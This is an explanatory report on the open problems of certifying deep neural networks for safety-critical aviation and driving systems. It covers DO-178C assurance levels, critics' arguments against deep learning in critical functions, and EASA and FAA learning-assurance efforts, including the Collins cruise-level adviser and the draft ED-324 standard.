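# Open problems of deep learning in safety-critical systems: overfitting, rare situations, forgetting, unlearning and explanation

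## What certification demands and what a trained network is

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause comparable harm, such as an aircraft's flight controls, a car's brakes, a reactor shutdown system or a radiation therapy machine. In aviation and many other industries, such a system may enter service only after certification, in which an authority formally finds that it meets its safety requirements. Deep neural networks are programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Manufacturers want them in critical systems because they can do things that nobody knows how to program by hand, such as picking out a distant aircraft in a camera image. But they may perform worse in operation than in tests, and their inner workings are hard to inspect, which makes them hard to certify. Some proposals would keep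 networks out of critical functions altogether. Others rely on new forms of assurance, on designs that limit the harm an untrusted network can do, or on larger models and operating experience.

Aviation has unusually explicit safety targets and a strong safety record. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) cites a fatality risk for commercial jets of 0.11 per million flights in 2022. At that rate, a person who took one flight a day would fly for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

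### Certifying a conventional function

Certification of an aircraft function starts with hazard analysis. Engineers list the ways the function could fail, by giving no output or false output, and work out how each failure would affect the aircraft and the people in it. They classify failures by the severity of these effects, which depends on how the function is used, regardless of the technology that performs it. For example, a camera in the nose of an aircraft might feed software that detects other aircraft and reports their positions. Analysts might class a missed aircraft as a minor failure if the software only draws a marker on a display for a pilot who is already watching the sky, but the same miss can end in a mid-air collision if the aircraft steers itself by those reports.

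*AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance for large airliners, gives a tolerable average probability per flight hour for each class of failure. The class also determines the assurance level, from A to D, which is the rigour required of an item. DO-178C, an industry standard that American and European regulators both accept, defines that rigour for software. The table combines the FAA's probabilities with the required test coverage from *DO-178C Guidance*, a summary by the software-testing vendor Rapita Systems, and the number of objectives from a second Rapita summary.

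| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable probability per flight hour | DO-178C objectives | What tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less | 71 | as B, plus every condition within a decision |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too burdened to rely on | about 10⁻⁷ or less | 69 | as C, plus both outcomes of every decision |
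| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin | about 10⁻⁵ or less | 62 | as D, plus every statement of code |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin | about 10⁻³ or less, with no proof required | 26 | every requirement |

The target for level A amounts to one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives this figure from the requirement that all systems together should cause less than one accident in ten million hours. A large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each condition is allowed a hundredth of that rate. The FAA treats such numbers as guidelines that supplement engineering judgement. It also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, and it treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. A second camera running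 the same software therefore adds little protection against a flaw in that software.

Failure probabilities suit parts that wear out or break, but a software mistake is present from the first flight and takes effect whenever circumstances trigger it. Engineers once found such mistakes by exhaustive testing, which the FAA acknowledges is impossible or impractical for complex systems. It instead accepts development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. Under the FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017), the developer should satisfy every DO-178C objective for the assigned software level and produce records showing this.

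Engineers draw this work as a V. The left arm runs down from the requirements for the aircraft to those for its systems, then its software, then to a design and finally to code. Engineers then work up the right arm, testing each stage against the requirements at the same height on the left, starting with pieces of code and ending with the whole aircraft. Traceability connects the two arms. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes the rule that links run in both directions between requirements and code, so that a requirement justifies each line of code on board.

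Structural coverage then measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Level A calls for modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), under which tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose conventional software raises an alert when another aircraft is near and is either closing or crossing. The three conditions allow eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

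- near and closing (alert);
- closing but not near (no alert);
- near, but neither closing nor crossing (no alert);
- near and crossing (alert).

Coverage is informative because the tests come from the requirements. Code that the tests never reach points to a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for. DO-178C does not explain why all these activities should result in safe software, so a report published by the FAA had to reconstruct the argument from what the standard contains or implies.

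Cars follow a similar scheme under the standard ISO 26262, where the required integrity level depends on how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and whether a driver could still regain control.

### A detector built by training

A team that built the aircraft detector as a deep network would write no rules about wings or engines. It would collect images, and people would label each one "aircraft" or "no aircraft". An image enters the network as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. A layer of simple units called neurons processes the list. Each neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. One common choice, ReLU, outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. In symbols, a ReLU layer turns its input x into

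h = max(0, Wx + b),

where W is the table of weights and b the list of constants. The output of one layer is the input of the next, and "deep" means that there are several. The last layer produces a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of an aircraft. (A practical detector also outputs a position, by the same means.) With an image of 100 by 100 pixels and 500 neurons in the first layer, that layer alone has five million weights.

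The weights start at random values, so the first scores are worthless. Training improves them by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is:

L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ, w), yᵢ).

Here f(xᵢ, w) is the score for training image i under the weights w, yᵢ is the correct label, ℓ is a penalty that grows with the difference between them, and the sum runs over all n images. Gradient descent works out, for every weight, how much a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it:

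w ← w − η∇L(w).

Here ∇L is that set of slopes and η is the size of the step. The computer repeats the step many thousands of times, usually on small batches of images. The loss rarely reaches zero, according to the National Academies, and zero loss on the training images would not guarantee zero loss on new ones.

For this reason, developers split their images into three sets. They fit the weights on the training data. They use the validation data to compare versions and choose settings that gradient descent does not adjust, such as the number of layers. They hold back the test data until the end to estimate the error on images that had no influence on the design. This estimate is only as reliable as the separation between the sets. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024), Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues warn that nearly identical frames from one video sequence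 can end up in separate sets. A detector trained on one second of an encounter and tested on the next would score well without showing that it can handle new encounters.

After training, the team freezes the weights. Running the frozen network on new images is called inference, and it is the only part that happens in flight. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer stress in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the network responds consistently to similar inputs rather than randomly, though it relies on correlations in its data. They also note that training takes place on powerful computers with tools that may not suit avionics, and that moving the network to the smaller computer on board can change its behaviour slightly unless engineers control the transfer.

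### Where the two collide

The first problem is at the top of the V, in the requirements. Engineers can write "Detect every aircraft within three kilometres", but nobody can specify what an aircraft looks like in pixels against every cloud, at every angle and through every dirty lens. Vidot and colleagues make the same point about runways, which developers would describe with millions of images, hoping that the data complete the requirement. Engineers can still define the operational domain, the stated range of conditions in which the system is meant to work, but they must then argue that the images represent it.

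Removing examples of a dangerous manoeuvre from the training data does not guarantee that a network will never suggest it. Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, trained networks of several sizes on the same data to suggest manoeuvres for a car on a highway. They first checked that the data contained no examples of the car swerving left with another vehicle alongside. They then tried to compute mathematically the fastest leftward movement each network could suggest with a vehicle on the car's left. For the five networks where the computation finished, this maximum ranged from 0.47 to 2.11 metres per second, and not every network met the safety requirement.

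Traceability fails at the bottom of the V. The code that multiplies and adds is short, and a developer can justify each line. But the network's behaviour lies in the five million weights that the code reads, and a developer cannot trace any one of them to a requirement, such as detecting aircraft at three kilometres. A reviewer therefore cannot tell whether a weight of 0.0317 is correct.

Structural coverage is a poor measure of how well a neural network has been tested. Every image passes through every neuron, so, as Bezzecchi and colleagues observe, a single test case can yield 100 percent structural coverage. A photograph of an empty sky would do this without showing whether the network can detect aircraft. Cheng and colleagues note that if the activation function is a smooth curve, the code has no branches and one test satisfies MC/DC. With ReLU, every neuron contains a branch, and they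 judge MC/DC intractable because the branching possibilities grow exponentially with the number of neurons. That judgment depends on how one reads the criterion. Taken literally, it would require each neuron to be on in one test and off in another, which a modest batch of images might achieve but which would reveal little about the detector. The exponential growth is in the number of on-off combinations across all neurons, and the combination determines which calculation the network performs on a given image. Testing every combination would be more informative, but a network with 1,000 neurons has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, far too many to test.

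Trained networks also fit the failure-rate targets poorly. An error rate of 5 percent is considered excellent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The National Academies compare this with the 10⁻⁹ that critical subsystems must reach, and consider the gap essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone. The comparison is loose because one figure is per image and the other concerns failures in operation, where a detector gets many successive frames of an approaching aircraft. But those frames resemble one another, so a network that misses the aircraft in one may well miss it in the next. Even a hundredfold improvement on 5 percent would leave a factor of several hundred thousand, and ordinary testing cannot demonstrate rates near 10⁻⁹ in any practical number of hours. Regulators have begun to develop a substitute for the lost evidence, called learning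 assurance, which replaces the V-shaped process with a W-shaped one.

### What the weaknesses leave unanswered

Each known weakness of networks undermines a particular part of the conventional case for certification. A detector may overfit, meaning it fits peculiarities of its training images that do not hold for new ones, and the certifier then cannot tell whether its reported performance will hold in flight. Distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it receives in use, raises the same doubt about a detector trained on images taken over Arizona and used over Norway. Dangerous situations can be so rare that the data contain few or no examples, which leaves it uncertain whether a catastrophic miss is improbable enough for certification.

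Conventional systems must warn the crew of dangerous failures. But a network may return a confident score even for an out-of-distribution input, one unlike those its training data represent, so it is unclear what would trigger the warning.

Changing a trained network creates further problems. In catastrophic forgetting, a network abruptly loses earlier abilities when it trains on something new. An update that teaches the detector to detect drones could make it miss gliders, and it is unclear whether the old approval would still apply. Machine unlearning, the removal of chosen data or a chosen ability from a trained model, is hard to verify, although development assurance depends on showing that the developer has corrected each known error. Explanations might make up for the missing traceability, but only if they faithfully reflect why the network responded as it did. One example is feature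 attribution, which scores how much each part of an image contributed to the output. Underspecification means that many models fit and test equally well but behave differently in use, so a good test result does not show which of them is on the aircraft.

Published lists of such weaknesses differ. The National Academies name five challenges: statistical error, poor coverage of the input space, difficulty in recognising novelty, opaque internals, and adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes to an input that cause large mistakes. Abrecht and colleagues, engineers at Bosch, count fourteen "safety concerns", up from nine in a 2020 paper, and include label quality and the choice of performance measures. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, April 2026) adopts five limitations from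 earlier work, including heavy computing demands and physically implausible outputs such as pedestrians floating in mid-air, and notes that the field has no common taxonomy. None of the three lists includes forgetting or unlearning. Both problems arise only when someone changes a trained network, and Abrecht and colleagues assume a system that undergoes no major adaptation.

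## The view that deep networks do not belong in critical functions

Some critics conclude from these weaknesses that deep networks should stay out of any function whose failure could kill. Their case combines three claims that need separate evidence:

- Networks cannot be made safe. Their way of learning produces dangerous mistakes that further engineering will not remove.
- Networks cannot be shown to be safe. One of them might be reliable, but nobody could produce the evidence that certification requires.
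- Better alternatives exist. Some other method can do the same job without these faults.

If nobody can show that a network is safe, an authority must refuse it even if it is safe. The claim about alternatives matters because, without an alternative, a refusal forces the manufacturer to give up the function or leave it to a person. Of the four researchers discussed here, only Stephen Grossberg rejects deep learning outright for critical functions. The others make arguments that could support a ban, but they don't call for one.

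### Inputs unlike the training data

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that networks can handle inputs unlike their training examples. In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) describes a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to return whatever number they received. He wrote the numbers in binary, so that 12 became 1100, and trained the networks only on even numbers. They returned some new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd number, returning 14 for 15, for example. Adding neurons and layers did not help.

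The cause is the last binary digit, which is 0 for every even number. The correct output for that digit was always 0 in training, so gradient descent made the networks produce 0 there. The weights leading from the last input digit never changed, because each multiplied a zero. The training examples fitted both the rule "copy every digit" and the rule "copy the other digits and end with 0", and more even numbers would also have fitted both.

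Marcus argues more broadly that networks do well on inputs that lie between their training examples but cannot be relied on beyond them. Because training data are always finite, he reasons, a system in use will receive inputs that lie outside them, and developers cannot guarantee what the network will do with those inputs. He concludes that robust engineering with deep learning is hard, and cites researcher Léon Bottou's comparison with aircraft engines. Engineers build an engine from simpler parts whose performance they can guarantee, but machine learning offers no comparable guarantees.

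Marcus calls deep learning "one tool among many" and considers it valuable for perceptual classification when training data are plentiful and new cases resemble them, so his position falls well short of a ban. He also accepts that designers can build a missing rule into a network if they know it in advance. Convolution, for example, applies the same weights at every position in an image, which lets a network recognise an object wherever it appears. But designers cannot build in rules for situations they have not foreseen.

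Marcus listed ten limits of deep learning. He described it as data-hungry, shallow, opaque, cut off from prior knowledge, dependent on a stable world, not fully trustworthy and hard to engineer with. He also found it poor at hierarchical structure, open-ended inference and telling causes from correlations.

Deep networks have since overcome several of their limits with language. Marcus wrote that nobody, as far as he knew, had even tried to use deep learning on questions such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Large language models, which are deep networks trained to predict text, now routinely answer such questions. They can also use an invented word after a single definition and tell "John promised Mary to leave" from "John promised to leave Mary", both of which he had given as examples of what networks lacked. Much of this progress came from larger models and more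 data, which counts against the idea that such limits are inherent in the method.

The limits that matter most for certification have persisted more than the others. In 2025 the National Academies still named opaque internals and adversarial attacks among the challenges. Marcus also repeated his central point that year, arguing that large language models, too, generalise within the range of their training data and break down outside it.

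Missy Cummings, a former fighter pilot who directs George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center, makes a related argument about driving. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021), she distinguishes bottom-up reasoning, which builds a picture of the world from sensor data, from top-down reasoning, which fills gaps from experience and context. A driver who sees a lane marking half covered by snow uses both. She argues that machine learning supplies only the bottom-up kind, that top-down reasoning matters more as uncertainty grows, and that critical systems sometimes face great uncertainty. Staying in a clearly marked lane takes little top-down reasoning, while interpreting several conflicting road signs takes expert judgement. More training images can close a known gap, but engineers must collect data again for each new sensor and condition.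 She concludes that AI should not operate in safety-critical systems "without significant human oversight".

Cummings later served as senior safety adviser at the US highway safety regulator, and described several crashes in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. In March 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise hit the back of an articulated bus. According to Cruise, its model had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and had rejected correct readings from the car's laser sensor. The crash supports her claim that unfamiliar objects cause failures, but it fits her diagnosis less well. The software gave this estimate more weight than the sensor readings, which looks more like bad top-down reasoning than a lack of it. Engineers could also fix that fault by giving the laser readings more weight.

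More recently, Cummings tested cars on a track by driving them at 40 miles per hour towards an inflatable pedestrian. She told Duncombe (2026), in *Q&A*, that after a couple of hundred runs, one driver-assist system now on sale could not reliably detect a pedestrian. The finding is serious, but it concerns one product and does not show that every network would fail. On the podcast The Deep View she went further, saying that companies are "never going to solve" cars' difficulty in seeing the world correctly. Yet in IEEE Spectrum she rejected a ban on autonomous vehicles and asked regulators to set operating boundaries for them.

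Robotaxis already operate without anyone at the wheel. Waymo said in Colorado Politics' *What happens when robotaxis meet motorcades in DC?* (2026) that it had provided more than 20 million fully autonomous rides. Cummings replied in the same article that things will probably go well until bad weather, unusual crowds or a motorcade intervenes. Waymo employs remote workers to advise cars that freeze in unfamiliar situations, but says the car stays in control and can refuse their guidance. The service is evidence that networks can drive in ordinary traffic, though people still help with some of the hard cases.

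The number of rides does not show how safe the cars are. David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, said in WTOP News' *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026) that automated cars have driven too few miles for broad conclusions, and that gathering enough data could take several more years. His complaint is about the amount of evidence, so it does not support the stronger claim that nobody could ever show such a car to be safe.

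### Black boxes and readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin bases her objection on what people can know about a model. In outline, Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues:

1. A deep network is usually too complicated for anyone to follow, so people use a second model to explain it.
2. The explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the network perfectly, it could replace the network.
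3. People cannot tell which explanations are wrong, so they can trust neither the explanations nor the network.
4. An interpretable model, whose own workings people can follow, is often just as accurate.

She therefore proposes a rule for certain high-stakes decisions: nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well.

Her example for the third premise is a heat map that marks the parts of a photograph a network used. The map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute", so it doesn't explain why the network labelled the photograph a husky. This weakens one common form of explanation, but other evidence, such as extensive testing, might still justify trust in a network.

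The fourth premise depends on what Rudin calls the Rashomon set, which is all the models that fit a given dataset about equally well. A finite dataset often has many such models, and the more varied they are, the more likely it is that one of them is simple. Having so many models also causes underspecification, but Rudin sees it as an opportunity to choose a model that people can understand.

Finding that model can be computationally hard. One method searches a family of rule-based models for the one that minimises

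(share of training examples misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ = 0.01, each extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point. CORELS, a program that uses this approach, produced three rules to predict whether people in Broward County, Florida, would be arrested again. The rules involved age, sex and earlier offences, and were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 factors.

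But experts designed COMPAS rather than training it on data, as Rudin herself points out. It is a black box because its owner keeps it secret. The comparison therefore shows that simple rules can match a complicated product, but it does not test them against a deep network. It also uses records with meaningful entries such as age, whereas the individual pixels of a camera image have no such meaning, and Rudin acknowledges that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision.

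The model she proposes for images is itself a deep network. It compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training images, such as the head of a particular species of bird, and adds up the similarities to reach its answer. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they were derived from. Her argument therefore supports using a more readable deep network for an aircraft detector. It would take experiments to find out whether such a network would satisfy a certifier.

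### Adaptive resonance theory

Grossberg, who has modelled brains mathematically for decades, criticises deep learning and proposes a replacement. In *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence* (2020), he points out that every input passes through the same set of weights. Each training step adjusts them to the current examples without accounting for earlier ones, so catastrophic forgetting can erase an unpredictable part of what the network has learned. Even when the network's predictions are accurate, nobody knows their basis. He concludes that people cannot confidently use such an algorithm for urgent decisions, including medical ones.

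Researchers have devised remedies for forgetting, such as slowing changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. Grossberg compares these remedies to epicycles, the extra circles that astronomers added to Ptolemy's model of the solar system, because they leave the basic learning rule in place. His objection about forgetting applies less to a detector whose weights stay frozen in flight, but the lack of a basis for its predictions remains a problem.

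Grossberg introduced adaptive resonance theory (ART) in 1976. An ART network stores categories, each with a prototype of the features that it expects, and handles an input in five steps:

1. The input I activates a set of features.
2. These features send signals to the stored categories, which compete. The category with the strongest signal wins.
3. The winner sends back its prototype. Only features present in both the input and the prototype stay active. Call this overlap X*.
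4. The network compares the match ratio |X*|/|I|, the share of the input's features that the prototype confirms, with a threshold ρ, the vigilance.
5. If the ratio is at least ρ, the network enters "resonance" and learns, refining the prototype. If it is lower, a reset switches the winner off and the search moves to another category. When no stored category matches well enough, the network starts a new one.

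If an input has ten active features and the winning prototype contains seven of them, the ratio is 0.7, so the network accepts the match at a vigilance of 0.5 but resets at 0.8. In a simulation with the first 20 letters of the alphabet, a vigilance of 0.5 produced four broad categories and 0.8 produced nine narrower ones.

An input that matches a stored prototype poorly cannot alter it, which protects old knowledge. Carpenter and Grossberg demonstrated this by removing the feedback from the prototypes. When they repeatedly showed the network four patterns in the order A, B, C, A, D, it kept moving A from one category to another. Learning became stable when they restored the feedback.

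A version called fuzzy ARTMAP also learns to predict labels. It links categories of inputs to categories of outcomes, and after a wrong prediction it raises the vigilance just enough to force a new search. Each input category sets a permitted range for every feature, so people can read it as a rule, for example that patients whose symptoms and test results fall within certain ranges will stay in hospital for a certain time.

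A system that uses ART to retrieve part designs helped Boeing design the 777, but retrieving a part design is far less critical than steering an aircraft. Grossberg lists many other uses, including radar and sonar classification, medical prediction, driver assistance and the control of nuclear power plants, but does not give their failure rates. Although he says that ART has done well in benchmark studies, his survey of its applications does not compare it with deep networks on large image collections.

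Readable rules may also be harder to obtain from images. A rule over the raw pixels of a 100-by-100 image would contain a range for each of the 10,000 pixels, and no reviewer could check those ranges against a requirement to detect aircraft. Grossberg notes that in a brain, the visual cortex would process letters before they reached the categories. An aircraft detector based on ART would likewise need something to turn pixels into meaningful features, which is a large part of what deep networks do.

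### The facts on which the view depends

The case for keeping deep networks out of critical functions needs several factual premises:

- Operation must bring inputs that differ from the training data in ways that matter, and networks must fail on them too often for the function in question, even after developers add data and enlarge the models. The language limits that fell after 2018 are a reason for doubt, although answering questions well is a much lower standard than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.
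- No safeguard around the network can catch those failures in time. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich agrees, in National Academies' *Making machine learning safer in high stakes settings*, that learned systems tend to fail when they meet something new. He proposes detecting novelty, collecting more data, and then retraining and revalidating the system. If that works well enough, a fallible network could still be part of a safe system.
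- Testing, analysis and operating records must be unable to give an authority enough confidence in a network whose workings nobody can follow. Cummings does not go this far, since she asks companies and regulators to develop clear test criteria for systems with AI in them.
- For the claim about alternatives, another method must perform as well on the same task, including perception from images. Cummings doubts that one popular candidate would help: she expects combinations of networks with symbolic AI, which encodes facts and rules explicitly, to remain brittle.

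## The view that assurance can be extended to learned systems

Aviation regulators and standards bodies accept much of the criticism of deep networks but do not rule out using them in aircraft. They reason from development assurance, the systematic search for errors that authorities already accept for conventional software. If engineers can search for errors in data and training just as systematically, an authority could come to trust a trained network on similar grounds. Regulators want to begin with functions whose failure would do little harm, and to decide from that experience whether to go further.

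### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this approach learning assurance. The definition that Bezzecchi and colleagues reproduce covers all the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The learned component should then meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, generalise well enough to new data and be robust.

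"Errors" here means mistakes made during development, such as a wrong label, a season missing from the images, or a test image included in the training set by accident. A detector may still miss some aircraft after its developers have corrected all such mistakes, so the definition requires a specified level of performance rather than a component that is never wrong.

The method grew out of two joint studies by EASA and Daedalean, a Zurich company that develops a camera-based detector much like the one in the running example. EASA credited the first study with the W-shaped cycle and called it a major step towards defining learning assurance. The second used Daedalean's traffic detector as its test case and covered the remaining steps, according to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021), which reprints the company's announcement. Daedalean hoped to certify a product and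 helped design the test that product would have to pass. Its involvement gave the method a realistic example, but is also a reason for people without a commercial interest to scrutinise the method.

### The W-shaped process

The W joins two Vs. The first runs from the requirements for the learned component down to its data and training, then up to verification of the trained model. The second runs from that model down to the software and hardware on board, then up to tests of the whole system. EASA's guidance places one V above the other, but the activities are largely the same.

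Applied to the aircraft detector, with invented figures, the process has eight steps:

1. **Operational domain.** The team states the conditions in which the detector must work, for example daylight, at least five kilometres of visibility, and other aircraft up to three kilometres away. Hazard analysis sets the assurance level, as it would for any other function. The team then writes measurable requirements, such as detecting 95 percent of aircraft in that range. It also draws a boundary around the "machine learning constituent", which is the network plus the code that prepares its images and processes its scores. Certifiers treat everything inside the boundary as one unit.

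2. **Data requirements.** The team turns the domain into demands on the images. It might distinguish three bands of distance, four kinds of light, four backgrounds, five types of aircraft and six viewing angles. That makes 3 × 4 × 4 × 5 × 6 = 1,440 combinations, and the team must say how many images each one needs.

3. **Data checks.** Reviewers check that the images are complete, accurate and correctly labelled, and that the training, validation and test sets are separate. A collection of 100,000 images would give about 69 per combination if it were spread evenly. Ordinary flights would instead yield thousands of airliners against blue sky and perhaps no gliders against snow in low sun, so the team would have to go and collect those.

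4. **Training.** Developers train the network on the ground and document every stage from raw images to final weights. An auditor still can't ask which requirement justifies a particular weight, but can find out which images and settings produced this version of the detector. EASA wants developers to qualify their training tools if they claim that the tools themselves provide assurance, though it prefers them to rely on those tools as little as possible.

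5. **Model verification.** The team measures the trained model on independent data that reflect operation, and tests how it responds to noise and small changes. EASA also asks for quantified bounds on generalisation, which its MLEAP research project has studied. Results for separate conditions matter as much as the average. If low sun accounts for 5 percent of the test images, a detector that finds 60 percent of aircraft in low sun and 97 percent otherwise still scores just over 95 percent overall.

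6. **Conversion to the embedded version.** The computer on board may store numbers more coarsely than the one used for training. With steps of 0.01, a weight of 0.0317 becomes 0.03. Millions of such changes can push a borderline score below the threshold for an alert. Developers must document the conversion and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour.

7. **Verification again.** Engineers run the converted model on the intended hardware and compare its results with those of the original. DO-178C still governs the code, and a sister standard governs the hardware. But Bezzecchi and colleagues note that engineers can't confirm the model's fidelity by checking individual pieces of software or hardware. They must assess it after integration, here with the real camera and display. If the hardware later changes, they must work out which parts of the assurance to repeat.

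8. **Monitoring in service.** The operator records data for safety assessment and accident investigation. In a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests asking how the applicant will detect declining performance, drifting data and unexpected behaviour. The weights stay frozen meanwhile. Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, told the journalist Scerri that the company "locks" its algorithm after verification and can load improved versions as periodic updates.

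Steps 2 and 3 replace a requirement nobody could write, a description of every aircraft in pixels, but they are only as good as the team's list of conditions. If nobody thought of a dirty lens, all 1,440 combinations could be full and the detector could still fail when the lens is dirty. This is the gap Marcus pointed to. Monitoring may reveal it later, which is tolerable when a miss only leaves a marker off a screen, but much less so when it leads to a collision.

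### European standards and American projects

EASA has started with general guidance. It published a roadmap in 2020, guidance for the simplest applications in 2021, and a fuller Concept Paper, Issue 2, in March 2024. EASA describes the Concept Paper as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. Applicants can already use it, because EASA can attach special conditions to individual projects while formal rules are pending.

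The guidance sorts applications by how they divide work between people and machines. At Level 1 the system assists a person, at Level 2 it cooperates with one and may act under supervision, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention. These numbers are separate from the assurance levels A to D. A Level 1 system could still need a high assurance level if a pilot could not notice its mistakes. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

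EASA took a first step towards formal rules on 10 November 2025, when it published the proposal NPA 2025-07. The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. The aviation news outlet AIN (2025) reported that it covers assurance, human factors and ethics, and encourages "controlled experimentation" in lower-risk areas. A second proposal, due in 2026, is to apply this general framework to individual parts of aviation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported on 10 September 2026 that comments on the first proposal had closed in March, but EASA had not yet responded to them or published the second. The second proposal does not appear to have come out by early October.

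EASA's guidance has meanwhile moved ahead of its rules. In June 2026 EASA released a proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper (EASA, 2026), with comments due by 12 August. It extends the guidance to Level 3, where the responsible person may be far away or absent, and to symbolic AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Issue 3 explores what assurance for such systems might involve but does not give applicants permission to fly them.

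The FAA has given priority to applications. It held technical meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023 and published a roadmap in 2024. The agency asks applicants to use existing processes where these are adequate. It settles what is new about each project in an "issue paper", a formal agreement on how the applicant will show compliance. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" systems, which have fixed weights, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in use, and limits initial approvals to learned systems. The FAA favours starting with level D advice to pilots and with lower-risk settings such as drones, experimental aircraft and cargo flights.

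An applicant in Europe can therefore see early what the authority will probably ask for, though those demands have been tried on few finished products. An American applicant negotiates over a real product, but the agreement may not help a company with a different product. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, warn that manufacturers may have to do the certification work twice, at a cost that could keep useful systems out of aircraft. They call for a single standard, which is unsurprising because their employers would bear that cost. DO-178C, which both authorities accept, is a good precedent for such a standard.

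### The Collins cruise-level adviser

The FAA's approach has produced one well-described case. Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, developed a function called Recommended Cruise Level, which suggests the best altitude to a pilot. A conventional algorithm can calculate this but needs a lot of computing, so Collins replaced it with a compact neural network.

Collins and the FAA chose the function because little could go wrong. It only makes recommendations, a pilot decides whether to follow them, and it is assigned to level D. They could work out what evidence a network needs without exposing anyone to much risk. As Bezzecchi and colleagues relate, Collins submitted a white paper with three kinds of material:

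- the design of the network, its intended use and its operational domain;
- the training data, how Collins had collected and selected them, and the training procedure, including tools and settings;
- test results showing that the trained model met its requirements for accuracy and reliability and the criteria for an advisory function.

The two sides then agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper. The paper applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment. The network had to meet the usual level of rigour even though it was only one part of a larger piece of software.

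Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that existing processes can accommodate the certification of new machine-learning algorithms. This report relies on their account alone for the details of the case, and one of them, Darren Cofer, works at Collins. They document an agreed method of compliance but not a record of safe service.

The Collins case also avoids the hardest problem in the aircraft detector, which is that no algorithm can determine with certainty whether a grey smudge in a photograph is an aircraft. A conventional algorithm already computes the recommended altitude, so engineers can generate as many test cases as they like and have a reference answer for each. The Collins agreement is good evidence that a regulator and a company can settle on terms for a network that imitates a known calculation, but much weaker evidence that they can do so for perception.

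### Why levels A and B are excluded

EASA will initially accept only networks at levels C and D that developers have trained offline on labelled examples. Its reasons are that operators have little experience with machine learning and that there is no accepted technique for assuring it at the higher levels. The DO-178C requirements in the table suggest why such a technique is hard to find. Levels B and A require more test coverage than level C, but all of the extra is structural coverage, which reveals little about a network. The tolerable failure rate also falls a hundredfold with each step up from level C. Certifiers would therefore need far stronger evidence for networks at levels B and A, but their usual way of getting it would no longer work.

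The restriction applies even when the network is a small part of a larger system, because EASA holds the network to the full rigour of its own assigned level. A detector that draws markers for a pilot who is also keeping watch could qualify, but not one that steers the aircraft by itself, where a miss could be catastrophic.

The standard meant to bring the two authorities together has the same limit. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, set up a joint committee in 2019 that includes companies, universities and regulators. Its draft is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. According to the committee's slides for an FAA meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), developers may not use the standard if hazard analysis puts the function above level C. The first issue of the standard covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and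 air traffic control, but not information security or human factors. A second issue is to add more techniques, including reinforcement learning.

### What has been approved so far

The committee aimed to publish ED-324 in June 2026. The first SAE ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments, and a second was planned for March. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), issued that June, still listed ED-324 among the standards under development, and there was no sign of publication by early October. EUROCAE aims to publish a report of supporting information, with guidance on how to use the standard, in June 2027.

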